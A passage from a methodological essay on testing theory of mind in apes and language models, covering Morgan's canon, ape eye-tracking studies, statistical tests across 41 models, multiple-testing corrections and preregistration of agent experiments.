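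Morgan gave his own argument for the canon. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) do not set out to defend the canon in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, but they think philosophers have wrongly dismissed his argument. It assumes that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already explains everything useful that the animal does, the higher one would have brought no advantage and so would not have evolved.

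This argument applies only loosely to language models. Training resembles selection in that it tends to keep whatever improves prediction. But a shortcut that works for the Sally-Anne story may not work for all the novels, quarrels and court reports in the training data. The shortcut's success on one test is therefore little reason to think that training produced nothing beyond it.

A strong default can also hold back research. Karl von Frisch took decades to establish that honeybees tell each other where food is by dancing. Throughout that time there was a simpler explanation, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might never have discovered the dance language if he had accepted that explanation at the start.

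### Reading behaviour or reading minds

Chimpanzees tend to go for food that a dominant rival cannot see. They may work out what the rival sees, or they may follow a rule about behaviour, such as "leave food alone if a dominant animal has faced it". Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk emphasised this problem in 2003. An animal has no direct access to another's mind, so any test must supply an observable cue, and a critic can then propose a rule that links the cue to the prediction without mentioning a mental state.

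Bayes' rule shows why this is a problem. Let *T* be the hypothesis that the animal tracks mental states, *S* the hypothesis that it follows a behaviour rule, and *D* the data. Then

*P(T|D) / P(S|D) = [P(D|T) / P(D|S)] × [P(T) / P(S)]*

The term in the first square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better *T* predicts the data than *S* does. If both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, the ratio is 1 and the data do not change the odds, no matter how many trials of the same kind are added.

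In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tracked apes' eyes while the apes watched films. On screen, an actor in green watched a man in a King Kong suit hide a brick in one of two boxes, then left. While he was away, Kong moved the brick to the other box, then took it out and left with it. When the actor returned, the apes tended to look first at the box where he had last seen the brick. An ape going only by where the brick had most recently been would have looked first at the other box.

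Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, admired the method, but in *Apes Submentalise* she suggested that the apes might instead be using general processes of memory and attention, which she calls submentalising. For example, seeing the green shirt again could have revived a memory of where the brick was when green was last on the screen. She proposed a control film with coloured shapes in place of the actors.

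Krupenye, Kano and colleagues ran this control in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017). The apes attended to the key events but made far fewer anticipatory looks, and those looks showed no significant tendency towards the correct location. This counts against Heyes's explanation, but not decisively, because fewer looks give the test less power and the apes may just have found the shapes dull.

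The goggles test, which Heyes herself had proposed in 1998, was a better way to separate the hypotheses. Two groups learn different things about a new object from their own experience, then watch someone else use it. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues gave each of 47 apes experience with one of two cloth barriers. The barriers looked identical from a distance, but apes could see through one of them from close up. All the apes then watched the same film, in which the actor hides behind such a barrier while Kong moves the object and then takes it away. If apes use their own experience to judge what the actor can see, only those that know the barrier as opaque should expect him to search the original box.

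The team measured where each ape looked during the six seconds while the actor reached between the boxes. Each ape's score was its looking time at the original box minus its looking time at the other box, divided by the sum of the two, so an ape that split its time evenly scored zero. The opaque group favoured the original box (*p* = 0.019), the see-through group showed no clear preference (*p* = 0.42), and the difference between the groups had a *p*-value of 0.033.

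The design is very good, because Heyes's explanation about the shirt cannot account for a difference between groups that watched the same film. The statistics are less convincing. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box and contributed no score. The apes' first looks, the measure that Heyes had highlighted in the 2016 study, did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.46). To keep the overall false-positive rate at 0.05 with two measures, a researcher might require a *p*-value below 0.025 for each, and the reported 0.033 would not meet that threshold. The team also switched from black to white barriers partway through, after the black ones caused problems, and analysed only the trials with white barriers.

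Kano and colleagues concede that a behaviour rule could still explain the result. The apes might have learned whether the barrier blocks a line of sight, then applied the rule that people search for an object where they last had a clear view of it. Apes might instead track something simpler than a belief, such as the last place where the actor encountered the object. This would let them predict where the actor will search when an object changes location, but it would fail in tests where the actor is wrong about what the object *is*.

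The second suggestion is a useful rival because it makes a new prediction. The line-of-sight rule is harder to assess. An ape that learns from its own experience what blocks a view, and uses this to predict where someone else will search, is already doing much of what tracking another's perception involves. If critics can add another clause to the rule after each result, the rule will always fit the data as well as mind-reading does, so the likelihood ratio will be 1 for every possible experiment. Fitzpatrick calls it excessive to demand data that allow only one interpretation, since scientists can almost never provide them.

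The history of this research also gives reason to be cautious about concluding that an ability is absent. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017) recounts that researchers thought for many years that great apes do not understand false beliefs, because chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans had repeatedly failed the tests. Kano and colleagues count the test in that study, in which apes had to help a person, among several that apes have since passed. Researchers still dispute how to interpret these results, but the earlier failures depended at least partly on the kind of test.

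### Why language models are a harder case

Language models call for more caution than apes mainly because their training data are full of people explaining what somebody believes and will do as a result. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of theory of mind in a model than in an ape.

Suppose, for illustration, that a respondent who tracks beliefs passes a test 90% of the time, and that we start with even odds on whether a given respondent does. If respondents who don't track beliefs pass only 10% of the time, one pass raises the probability that this one does to 90%. If they pass 80% of the time because similar stories are common in what they have read, a pass raises it only to about 53%. The same behaviour is weaker evidence in the second case because there are more ways to pass.

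The training data also make it more plausible that a model has theory of mind, as Kosinski argued, and apes get no comparable training. So exposure to text is a reason to distrust familiar tests, but it does not by itself make theory of mind unlikely. Passing can again count as evidence of the ability if the tests are new and shortcuts fail on them.

Chimpanzees also share a recent ancestor with us, which makes it more plausible that similar behaviour has similar causes. Language models have no such ancestry, so this argument for interpreting apes' behaviour generously doesn't apply to models.

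People readily attribute minds to chatbots. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that used simple text rules to turn users' statements back into questions, and was startled by how quickly people treated it as if it understood them. Modern chatbots write far better and refer to themselves as "I". This tendency is a good reason to fix the scoring in advance and to distrust impressions from conversation, but it doesn't make it less likely that a model tracks beliefs.

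It is also practical to put the burden on the claim that the ability is there, because researchers can gather strong evidence from language models quickly and easily. Kano and colleagues had 47 apes and analysed one trial from each, whereas a researcher with a language model can run thousands of new stories in an afternoon and change one detail at a time.

### Is the sceptical default itself a bias?

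Researchers usually take the absence of an ability as their null hypothesis. Andrews and Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, describe this practice and the concern that it biases the field against attributing human-like properties to animals. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich would instead use the hypothesis with the best evidence so far as the null. Dacey, in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, discusses two proposed replacements for Morgan's canon, evidentialism and choosing the null case by case.

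Part of the asymmetry has a statistical reason. A null hypothesis has to predict definite numbers. "Sarah is guessing" does this, but "Sarah has a theory of mind" predicts no particular score until we specify how accurate an animal with a theory of mind would be, so it is reasonable to test against guessing.

Researchers introduce bias when they treat a failure to reject the null hypothesis as proof that the ability is absent, or when they treat another explanation as the default. "The model memorised this story" is a claim about what was in the training data and how the model responds to changes in the wording. "The ape follows a line-of-sight rule" is a claim about what the ape has learned. Both claims may be true, but researchers need evidence for them too.

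The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two further errors in judging language models, which they call forms of anthropocentric bias. The first is overlooking obstacles that prevent a capable model from performing well. For example, early models failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" partly because models receive text in chunks of several letters, so the failure was poor evidence about what they understood. The second error is dismissing a model's way of solving a problem because people solve it differently. It would be an error of this kind to require human-like computation from a model when the claim is only that it tracks mental states.

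In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, makes the broadest attack on scepticism. He describes a pattern in which people start out committed to the view that some being lacks a capacity, see behaviour they would accept as evidence of it in anyone else, and then dismiss that behaviour as mere imitation. One of his examples is the poet Phillis Wheatley, who was enslaved in Boston. In 1772 eighteen prominent men examined her and attested that she had written her poems. Thomas Jefferson nevertheless denied that she was a poet, on grounds that she could not have refuted with any poem. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the error, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no equivalent in debates about AI.

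He does not think all scepticism falls into the trap. A critic can avoid it by committing, before the evidence arrives, to a measurable result that would change their mind. That result must also count as evidence if a human or an animal produced it.

Gilestro also states the charge formally. Suppose a critic says that real intelligence requires some essence *E*, but that behaviour and internal workings would look the same with or without it. Any data would then be equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and no experiment can provide evidence about *E*. The endlessly adjustable behaviour rule has the same defect.

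This argument works against critics who refuse to name a result that would change their mind. It is much weaker against scepticism about theory of mind in particular, and Gilestro himself leaves open whether high scores on theory-of-mind tasks amount to having the ability.

Gilestro treats it as a warning sign when critics hold machines to a different standard from humans. But applying the same standard means asking how else each respondent could have passed, as with the robot in the mirror test, and the answers will differ. Another of his warning signs is an objection to *how* a system performs when it performs well. The claim that a model tracks mental states, however, is partly a claim about how it gets its answers, so evidence about the process is relevant. Gilestro allows for this, since he counts such objections as a symptom only when critics apply them wholesale.

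### A default that evidence can overturn

The sound arguments for this burden of proof are about particular tests. Clever Hans's questioners unknowingly gave the horse cues, language models have read many stories like the ones in the tests, and readers are quick to see minds in fluent text. Each example suggests an alternative explanation to check before crediting a high score to the ability being tested. Together they support a conservative standard, under which researchers credit an ability only after ruling out chance and any simpler explanations that are plausible in that case.

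Neither general appeals to simplicity nor the idea that machines can only imitate justifies placing the burden of proof on the claim that an agent has theory of mind. The claim would be untestable if its supporters had to rule out every conceivable behaviour rule, or prove "real" understanding that has no observable consequences.

A sceptic can meet Gilestro's conditions and still keep the standard. She might agree to credit a model with tracking beliefs if it correctly answers 90% of a set of stories written after its training, on which the known shortcuts give wrong answers. If the model succeeds, the burden of proof moves to her. She can still propose another shortcut, but she has to say what it is and find a case where it predicts a different answer from belief-tracking.

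The same standard applies to claims that a model lacks theory of mind. When a model fails a test, a researcher can report that the test did not detect the ability. To conclude that the model lacks it, she has to show that a model with the ability would probably have passed, by ruling out obstacles such as confusing wording or an unfamiliar format. Until one side has met this standard, the question is open, and how to act depends on which mistake would do more harm.

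## How do researchers show that a score is not due to chance?

Chance is easier to rule out than a shortcut, because a respondent who guesses gets a predictable share of the answers right. Kosinski made lucky passes almost impossible by requiring sixteen correct completions per task. Most researchers score each answer separately and then calculate how often guessing would score as well. The calculation can go wrong if they run many tests and count any that pass, or if they treat near-copies of a question as separate evidence.

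Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) had to deal with both problems in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their study extends *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered study in which a GPT-3 model chose the right location in 74.5% of passages. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model, so nobody can repeat the original test.

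### From 192 passages to a p-value

In one of the stories, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. Sean either watches her or is out of the room. The passage ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the model has to supply the next word. The researchers also varied which location the passage mentions first and which it mentions last. These four differences, with two settings each, make 16 versions of each story, and 12 stories make 192 passages. A model that always names the object's real location, or always the last one mentioned, gets exactly half of them right.

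The first step is to read off the probabilities that the model gives to the two words and combine them:

*log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)*

If "box" has a probability of 30% and "basket" 10%, the log odds are log 3, or about 1.1. The value is positive when the model gives the place where Sean left the book a higher probability than the place where it is now, and negative when it gives a lower one. Unlike right-or-wrong scoring, log odds show how much more probable one answer was than the other. Using probabilities also removes the randomness of sampling one answer at a time, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it where possible.

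The second step is a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates the average effect of something from the ways it varies between groups. Leaving out the terms for the final sentence and the order of mention, it looks like this:

*log odds = a + b × knowledge + aₛ + bₛ × knowledge + error*

*Knowledge* is 1 if the character saw the move and 0 if not. Researchers want to estimate *b*, the average effect of the character's knowledge, which should be negative. The term *aₛ* allows scenario *s* to favour one location whatever the character knows, perhaps because wine is more often in a fridge than in a garage. The term *bₛ*, called a by-item slope, allows the effect of knowledge to be stronger in some scenarios than in others.

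The slopes are easy to leave out, but without them a strong effect in two or three oddly worded scenarios can look like a reliable effect in general. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a methods paper on eye movements, warns that omitting slopes produces false positives when the effect varies, though including every possible slope can make real effects harder to detect.

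The third step is a likelihood-ratio test. The researchers fit the regression twice, once with *b* and once without it, and compare how probable the data are under each version. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities. If knowledge has no average effect, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large studies. For GPT-3 in 2022 it was 18.6, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00002.

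### Correcting for 41 tests

With 41 models there are 41 such tests. If none of the models responded to the character's knowledge and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at a threshold of 0.05 would be

*1 − 0.95⁴¹ ≈ 0.88*

So if a researcher tested 41 models that ignore what Sean knows, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would seem to take it into account, and on average two would. The real tests are not independent, since all the models read the same passages and some are closely related, so false positives would tend to occur together.

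Trott and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false positive across all the tests at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, in this case 0.05/41, or about 0.0012. If it is at or below that threshold, the next is compared with 0.05/40, then the next with 0.05/39, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. That result and all results with larger p-values count as non-significant.

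A looser option is the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied it to the main tests and reported uncorrected p-values for the exploratory ones separately. Under this correction, the threshold for the fourteenth-smallest of 41 p-values would be 0.017, compared with 0.0018 under Holm-Bonferroni. The looser rule makes sense for choosing which models to examine further, but the stricter one seems right if a single positive result will be reported as theory of mind.

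### What the 41 models did

After the correction, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to the character's knowledge, all in the right direction. Their test statistics ran from 11.9 to 21.4, giving p-values from about 0.0006 down to 0.000004. These p-values are slightly too small, because the usual calculation assumes a large sample and there are only 12 scenarios. A t-test on 12 differences, one for each scenario, would give the weakest of the 14 results a p-value of about 0.0012, which still passes.

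The other 27 models may also respond to what the character knows, because the researchers found a clear average effect when they analysed all 41 together. The odds of the original location were about 4.5 times lower when the character had watched the move. They also tested seven larger models separately, and all seven were sensitive to what the character knew. Among the 41, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about eight percentage points in accuracy. This trend is more gradual than the one in Kosinski's scores, and it is based on many more models.

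A model can be sensitive without being accurate. Suppose a model's log odds are −1 when Sean is out of the room and −3 when he watches. The model responds to what Sean knows, but it favours the basket both times, so it gets every false-belief passage wrong and scores 50%. One of the seven larger models, a version of Mixtral, was sensitive but got only 57.8% right.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
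| Average of the 41 models | 56.4% |
| Best of the 41 (OLMo 2 13B) | 74.5% |
| GPT-3 in the 2022 study | 74.5% |
| People | 82.7% |

The score for people depends on which participants are counted. In the 2022 study, 1,156 people recruited online read one passage each, and the researchers excluded nearly half of them, mostly for failing to report where the object was at the start and the end. The researchers had preregistered this rule, and most of the wrong answers to the check named neither location, which suggests that people weren't paying attention. But people's accuracy was 55.8% before any exclusions. It was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's, when only the answers that named neither location were removed. The finding that people do better therefore applies only to those who were following the story, who are probably the right group for comparing abilities.

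A separate test gives further evidence of the gap. If a model's probabilities captured everything that drives human answers, adding the character's knowledge to a regression that already contained those probabilities wouldn't improve its predictions of what people say. It did improve them, for GPT-3 and for all 41 newer models. The human answers were the same in both analyses, but the test statistic was 30.4 in 2022, when the regression included by-item slopes, and between 123.6 and 195.4 in 2026, when it didn't. Much of this difference probably comes from the missing slopes. The conclusion holds either way, but in a closer case, leaving out the slopes could have changed the result.

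### Sixteen versions are not sixteen stories

A simpler analysis would count the right answers out of 192 and compare the total with guessing. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies between sets of passages, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 192) at chance, or 3.6 percentage points. But this calculation assumes that each passage provides independent evidence. If a model misinterprets "garage", it may answer many versions of the wine story incorrectly.

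Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. If each group has *m* questions and the correlation between answers in the same group is *ρ*, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

*1 + (m − 1)ρ*

With 16 versions and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4. The 192 passages then carry as much information as 48 independent ones, and the standard error doubles to 7.2 points. A model that gets 60% right would be 2.8 standard errors above chance if all 192 passages were treated as independent (*p* ≈ 0.006), but only 1.4 after accounting for the correlation (*p* ≈ 0.17).

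The 0.2 is an assumption for illustration, and the true value can vary widely between tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it at 0.74 for school mathematics problems generated from shared templates and at about 0.04 for programming tasks taken from the same software project.

| Correlation within a scenario | 192 passages are worth | Standard error at chance |
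|---|---|---|
| 0 | 192 | 3.6 points |
| 0.04 | 120 | 4.6 points |
| 0.2 | 48 | 7.2 points |
| 0.74 | 16 | 12.5 points |

For the Sean stories, the correlation may well be at the low end, because the right answer changes between versions. A model that always picks "box" gets half the versions right, so its errors partly cancel out within each scenario. With the mixed-effects model, there is no need to guess the correlation, because the model estimates from the data how much the effect varies between scenarios.

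Adding more versions of the same stories helps very little. If results on versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of versions of 12 scenarios would give only as much information as 60 independent passages, whereas 24 scenarios in 16 versions would give as much as 96. Qiu found the same effect in real answers. Scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when all of them came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still short of 95%, because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ, and 12 scenarios are only slightly better.

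### Should the threshold be 0.005?

Researchers who correct for many tests must still choose what error rate to aim for. In *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017), 72 researchers proposed lowering the usual p-value threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 and calling results between the two "suggestive".

Benjamin and colleagues argue for lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 mainly because fewer significant results would then be false. Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and detect 80% of the true ones. At a threshold of 0.05, they will get 80 true positives and 50 false ones, so 38% of the significant results are false. At 0.005, they will get only five false positives, or 6% of the significant results, provided they use samples about 70% larger so that they still detect 80% of true effects. Benjamin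 and colleagues estimate that psychology experiments test roughly one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, as in this example.

They also use Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 2.5 to 3.4, and a p-value of 0.005 to one of 14 to 26. If the odds were ten to one against an effect beforehand, a p-value of 0.05 would still leave them at about three to one against.

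Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, agreed that a p-value near 0.05 is never strong evidence but opposed a new universal threshold. They argued that nobody knows the share of hypotheses that are true well enough to base a threshold on it, and that it is unclear whether this share should be calculated for a field, a research team or all of science. They also questioned the evidence from replications. In psychology, about half of the results with p-values below 0.005 had held up when repeated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. They said this difference could partly be because some researchers had adjusted their analyses until their p-values fell just under 0.05. A stricter threshold would also require larger samples, which cost money that could pay for repeating other people's work.

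Lakens and colleagues want researchers to choose a threshold for each study before collecting data, by weighing the consequences of false positives against those of false negatives. They consider genetics, which Benjamin and colleagues had cited as a field with a very strict threshold, a poor precedent. Geneticists run so many tests that they need a tiny threshold for each one to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The Holm-Bonferroni correction likewise limits the overall false-positive rate when researchers test 41 models.

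The argument about cost is weaker for language models than for patients with a rare disease, because a researcher can usually write another dozen scenarios. Since the claim is also surprising and easy to get wrong, a threshold of 0.005 seems sensible, and giving the reasons for it in advance would satisfy both camps. All 14 sensitive models meet it individually. Keeping the chance of *any* false positive among the 41 tests at 0.005 would make at least one of the 14 fail, because the fourteenth-smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.0002.

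### Bayesian alternatives

Some researchers prefer not to use a threshold. A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for each possible accuracy and updates it with the results. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, a model that gets 143 of 192 independent questions right has a 95% probability of having a true accuracy between about 68% and 80%. If the 192 passages carry only as much information as 48 independent ones, the range is roughly 61% to 85%. This range is called a credible interval, and people often wrongly interpret a confidence interval the same way.

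A Bayes factor can also provide evidence that a model is guessing, which a p-value cannot do. Suppose a model gets 29 of 48 independent questions right. If a researcher compares guessing with "any accuracy from 0% to 100%", the result is twice as probable under guessing. But if the alternative is "any accuracy from 50% to 100%", which is arguably more sensible, the result is about equally probable under both explanations. Lakens and colleagues had this sort of sensitivity in mind when they objected to basing thresholds on Bayes factors. A researcher who uses Bayes factors should choose the alternative before seeing the data, for the same reason that a threshold should be chosen in advance.

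### Error bars for model evaluations

Many developers and researchers use none of these methods. Only 16% of more than 400 papers introducing AI benchmarks report any statistics, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

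In 2024, Miller, of Anthropic, recommended that researchers report a standard error with every score and adjust it when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the unadjusted one. Miller also recommended comparing two models by analysing the difference between their scores on each question. Both models tend to get the same questions wrong, and taking the difference removes this shared variation. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests the cruder rule of declaring a difference only when the two models' credible intervals do not overlap. This rule is safe, but it will miss some differences that Miller's paired comparison would detect.

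Miller's formulas rely on the average score over many independent questions following a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that the formulas' intervals are usually too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. The problem is most obvious when a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, because the formula then gives an accuracy of 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, an older formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with Bayesian intervals, gives 84% to 100%. For small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right error rate in their simulations.

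Theory-of-mind tests are often this small, so Bowyer and colleagues' advice suits them better than Miller's. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals for samples under 100. These intervals are computed by repeatedly resampling the data. Arawjo's own statistics package reports nothing for fewer than 15 items.

Arawjo also warns against running significance tests directly on grades from a language model, which researchers increasingly use to mark written answers. Doing so produces too many false positives, even when the grader agrees closely with people, because its remaining errors can favour one condition. Researchers can correct the result by having people grade a random subset of the answers and using those grades to estimate the model's bias. Trott and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the probabilities the tested model assigned to two words.

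Researchers also need to decide which score the error bar applies to. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, distinguish accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is harder to estimate, and NIST's *New Report*, which introduces their work, presents mixed-effects models as a promising method. Claims about theory of mind always concern the second, because they are meant to hold beyond the particular stories tested.

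### What a significant result leaves open

In the study of 41 models, the null hypothesis was that the character's knowledge has no average effect on the log odds. Rejecting it means that some difference between the true-belief and false-belief passages affects the model's predictions. That difference could be what Sean knows, but it could also be the wording, since the printed examples of false-belief passages contain phrases such as "while he is away", which a model may have learned to associate with people looking in the wrong place.

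The study found that wording can produce a reliable effect. Both people and models were more likely to pick the original location after "Sean thinks the book is in the" than after "Sean goes to get the book from the", perhaps because people tend to write "thinks" when someone is wrong. The effect in people was significant (*p* < 0.001), but it doesn't depend on what Sean saw.

Some models may also score well because they remember the passages from training. The researchers wrote the passages for the 2022 study so that GPT-3 could not have seen them, but they put their materials online before developers trained Llama 3, OLMo 2 and several of the other models.

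Trott and colleagues (2022) considered three interpretations of an above-chance score: the model attributes beliefs, the test is flawed, or the test works for people but not for models, just as the mirror test doesn't work for a robot programmed to pass it. They endorsed none of the three, and a smaller p-value would not have helped them choose.

They preferred the philosopher Marta Halina's suggestion, made about animals, to vary the reason why someone fails to see something. A respondent who understands seeing should treat closed eyes, an opaque barrier and a turned head alike, even though they look different. The only such reason in the 192 passages is that the character is somewhere else when the object moves.

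## What does preregistration prevent, and how far is it practised?

A correction for multiple testing works only if it accounts for every test the researcher ran. Trott and colleagues tested 41 models and reported all 41 results. A researcher who tries 41 prompts on one model and reports only the best result has run just as many tests, but readers see only one of them.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent keeps track of what its partner has seen. She has to choose a model and version, the wording of the prompt, and the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is). She also has to decide whether a vague answer counts as right, what to do with replies that her scoring program can't read, and when to stop collecting data. Methodologists call the freedom in these choices analytic flexibility, and they call exploiting it to get a significant result p-hacking.

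If the agent tracks nothing and she tries 12 independent analyses at a threshold of 0.05, the chance that at least one is significant is

*1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46*

Real analyses are rarely independent, because they reuse the same stories or replies. Two scoring rules that agree on most replies will usually produce false positives together, so trying the second adds less risk than an independent analysis would. If every pair of the 12 test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive falls to about 32%. With a correlation of 0.9 it is about 13%, still more than twice the 5% she would report. Flexible stopping also raises the false-positive rate, to about 14% if she checks the p-value after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05.

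A researcher can let the data influence her choice of analysis without being dishonest. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in 2013 that she has this problem even if she runs only one analysis, provided she would have chosen a different one for different data.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that agent studies are especially exposed to the problems preregistration is meant to prevent. Agent experiments are both cheap and flexible, whereas experiments on people are flexible but slow and expensive, and ordinary AI benchmarks are cheap but have fixed questions and scoring. Agent experiments also involve more choices, such as the agent's memory and tools, how many steps it may take, and how many other agents it meets.

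As a demonstration, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The experiment had 2,430 versions, covering every combination of nine models, three background instructions, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the anchoring index, but the results ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models that behaved like people and presented them as consistent evidence of human-like anchoring.

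Some of this spread is probably real, because models may differ in how strongly they anchor, and a distant anchor may work differently from a near one. But a reader who sees only the three human-like models cannot know that.

### What psychologists learned from eye movements

A preregistration is a public, time-stamped record of hypotheses, design and analysis plan that researchers make before collecting data. It commits them to one analysis, or to a listed set, so that the p-value is valid.

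Theory-of-mind researchers had their own reasons to take up preregistration. From 2007, several laboratories reported that infants and adults track false beliefs automatically. Participants watched a film like the Sally-Anne story while a camera recorded where they looked just before the character began to search. These tests are meant to detect what psychologists call implicit theory of mind. Some of the studies had fewer than ten participants per condition.

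In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, Kulke et al. (2018) preregistered replications of four influential tests, using the original films. They gave all four to 119 adults, and only one replicated fully.

| Original test | What the adults did in the replication |
|---|---|
| Low and Watts (2013) | Looked more where the character believed the object was, as in the original |
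| Schneider and colleagues (2012) | Looked differently depending on the character's belief, but not at the location where the original study found the effect |
| Surian and Geraci (2012) | Made first looks that fitted the character's true beliefs but not the false ones |
| Southgate and colleagues (2007), Senju and colleagues (2009) | Looked where the character's false belief pointed in one condition, and at the other box in the second |

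The last of these results suggests that the adults may have used a shortcut, simply looking where the object had last been. In both conditions, the object moves from the first box to the second and then leaves the scene. The character last saw it in the second box in one condition and in the first box in the other, but the adults favoured the second box both times.

Kulke and colleagues departed from their plan once, replacing one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction, with two-tailed tests because some results went the other way. For the test in the last row, the score across both conditions had a two-tailed p-value of 0.083. The planned test would have halved that to about 0.04, below the usual threshold. The switch was cautious, and the reversal in the second condition supports it. Readers can check this only because the plan was public and the researchers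 disclosed the change.

Kulke and colleagues then examined the one test that had replicated. In its practice films, the object always went to the side that would later be the right answer, and the actress turned towards that side just before the measurement began. They preregistered two more studies with edited films. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score was 0.29 with the original film (*p* = 0.009), 0.20 when they varied the side in the practice films (*p* = 0.135), and −0.08 when they also made the actress turn the other way (*p* = 0.652).

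They concluded that these cues, rather than beliefs, might explain the original result. That is plausible, but each group had only 16 to 20 people, and neither edited version differed significantly from the original (*p* = 0.58 and 0.08). If they are right, the case also shows a limit of preregistration, which guards against reporting chance results but not against misinterpreting repeatable ones. This result was repeatable and may have depended on which way an actress turned.

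### ManyBabies 2

ManyBabies is a consortium of more than 800 researchers who repeat infant studies in many laboratories at once. For its second project, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. They began with telling knowledge from ignorance, which is simpler than telling true beliefs from false ones. *A theoretically driven meta-analysis of implicit theory of mind studies* found that the replicable evidence came largely from tests of "factive" states, such as knowing, which can only be about something true.

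In the films, one character chases another through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. Four practice films show that the chaser wants to find the other character. In the test film, that character hides in one box and then moves to the other, while the chaser either watches the move or is behind a door. The chaser then enters the tunnel, and the film freezes for four seconds while the researchers record which exit the participant looks at. Participants who track what the chaser knows should look more at the exit beside the occupied box if the chaser saw the move than if it didn't.

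The adults behaved as predicted. The toddlers looked towards the occupied box in both conditions, but they did so more when the chaser had not seen the move, which was the opposite of the prediction.

Researchers could easily invent an explanation for this result afterwards, or conclude that toddlers don't track knowledge. The team had guarded against the second risk by writing in their plan that a negative result would not justify firm conclusions, because they had designed the films to match later false-belief versions rather than to be as simple as possible. The abstract they drafted before collecting data left a gap for the result, to be filled with "SUPPORT" or "NO SUPPORT".

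*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that several ManyBabies projects, including its own, produced null results or the opposite of what researchers had predicted. Larger samples made it clearer which effects were robust, but did not settle what it means when a baby looks longer at something. Likewise, testing a language model on ten thousand questions will make it clearer which effects are robust, but will not settle what its answers mean.

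### What an agent study should fix in advance

Vaccaro offers a preregistration template for experiments with AI agents. The table below applies the same idea to an invented study in which an agent can tell its partner that someone has moved a shared file.

| What to fix | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The agent reports the move more often if its partner missed it than if its partner saw it |
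| Model snapshot | Exact version and access date, temperature, tools, memory, and limits on steps and retries |
| Prompts | The full text of every instruction, word for word |
| Number of runs | 60 scenarios in two versions, five runs of each, with no early stopping |
| Unit of analysis | The scenario, after averaging over its runs |
| Exclusions | Rerun an unreadable reply once, then count it as not reporting the move |
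| Primary measure | The difference between the two versions in the share of runs where the agent reports the move |
| Threshold | *p* < 0.005, two-tailed |
| Robustness checks | Three listed rewordings and two other named models, with every result published |
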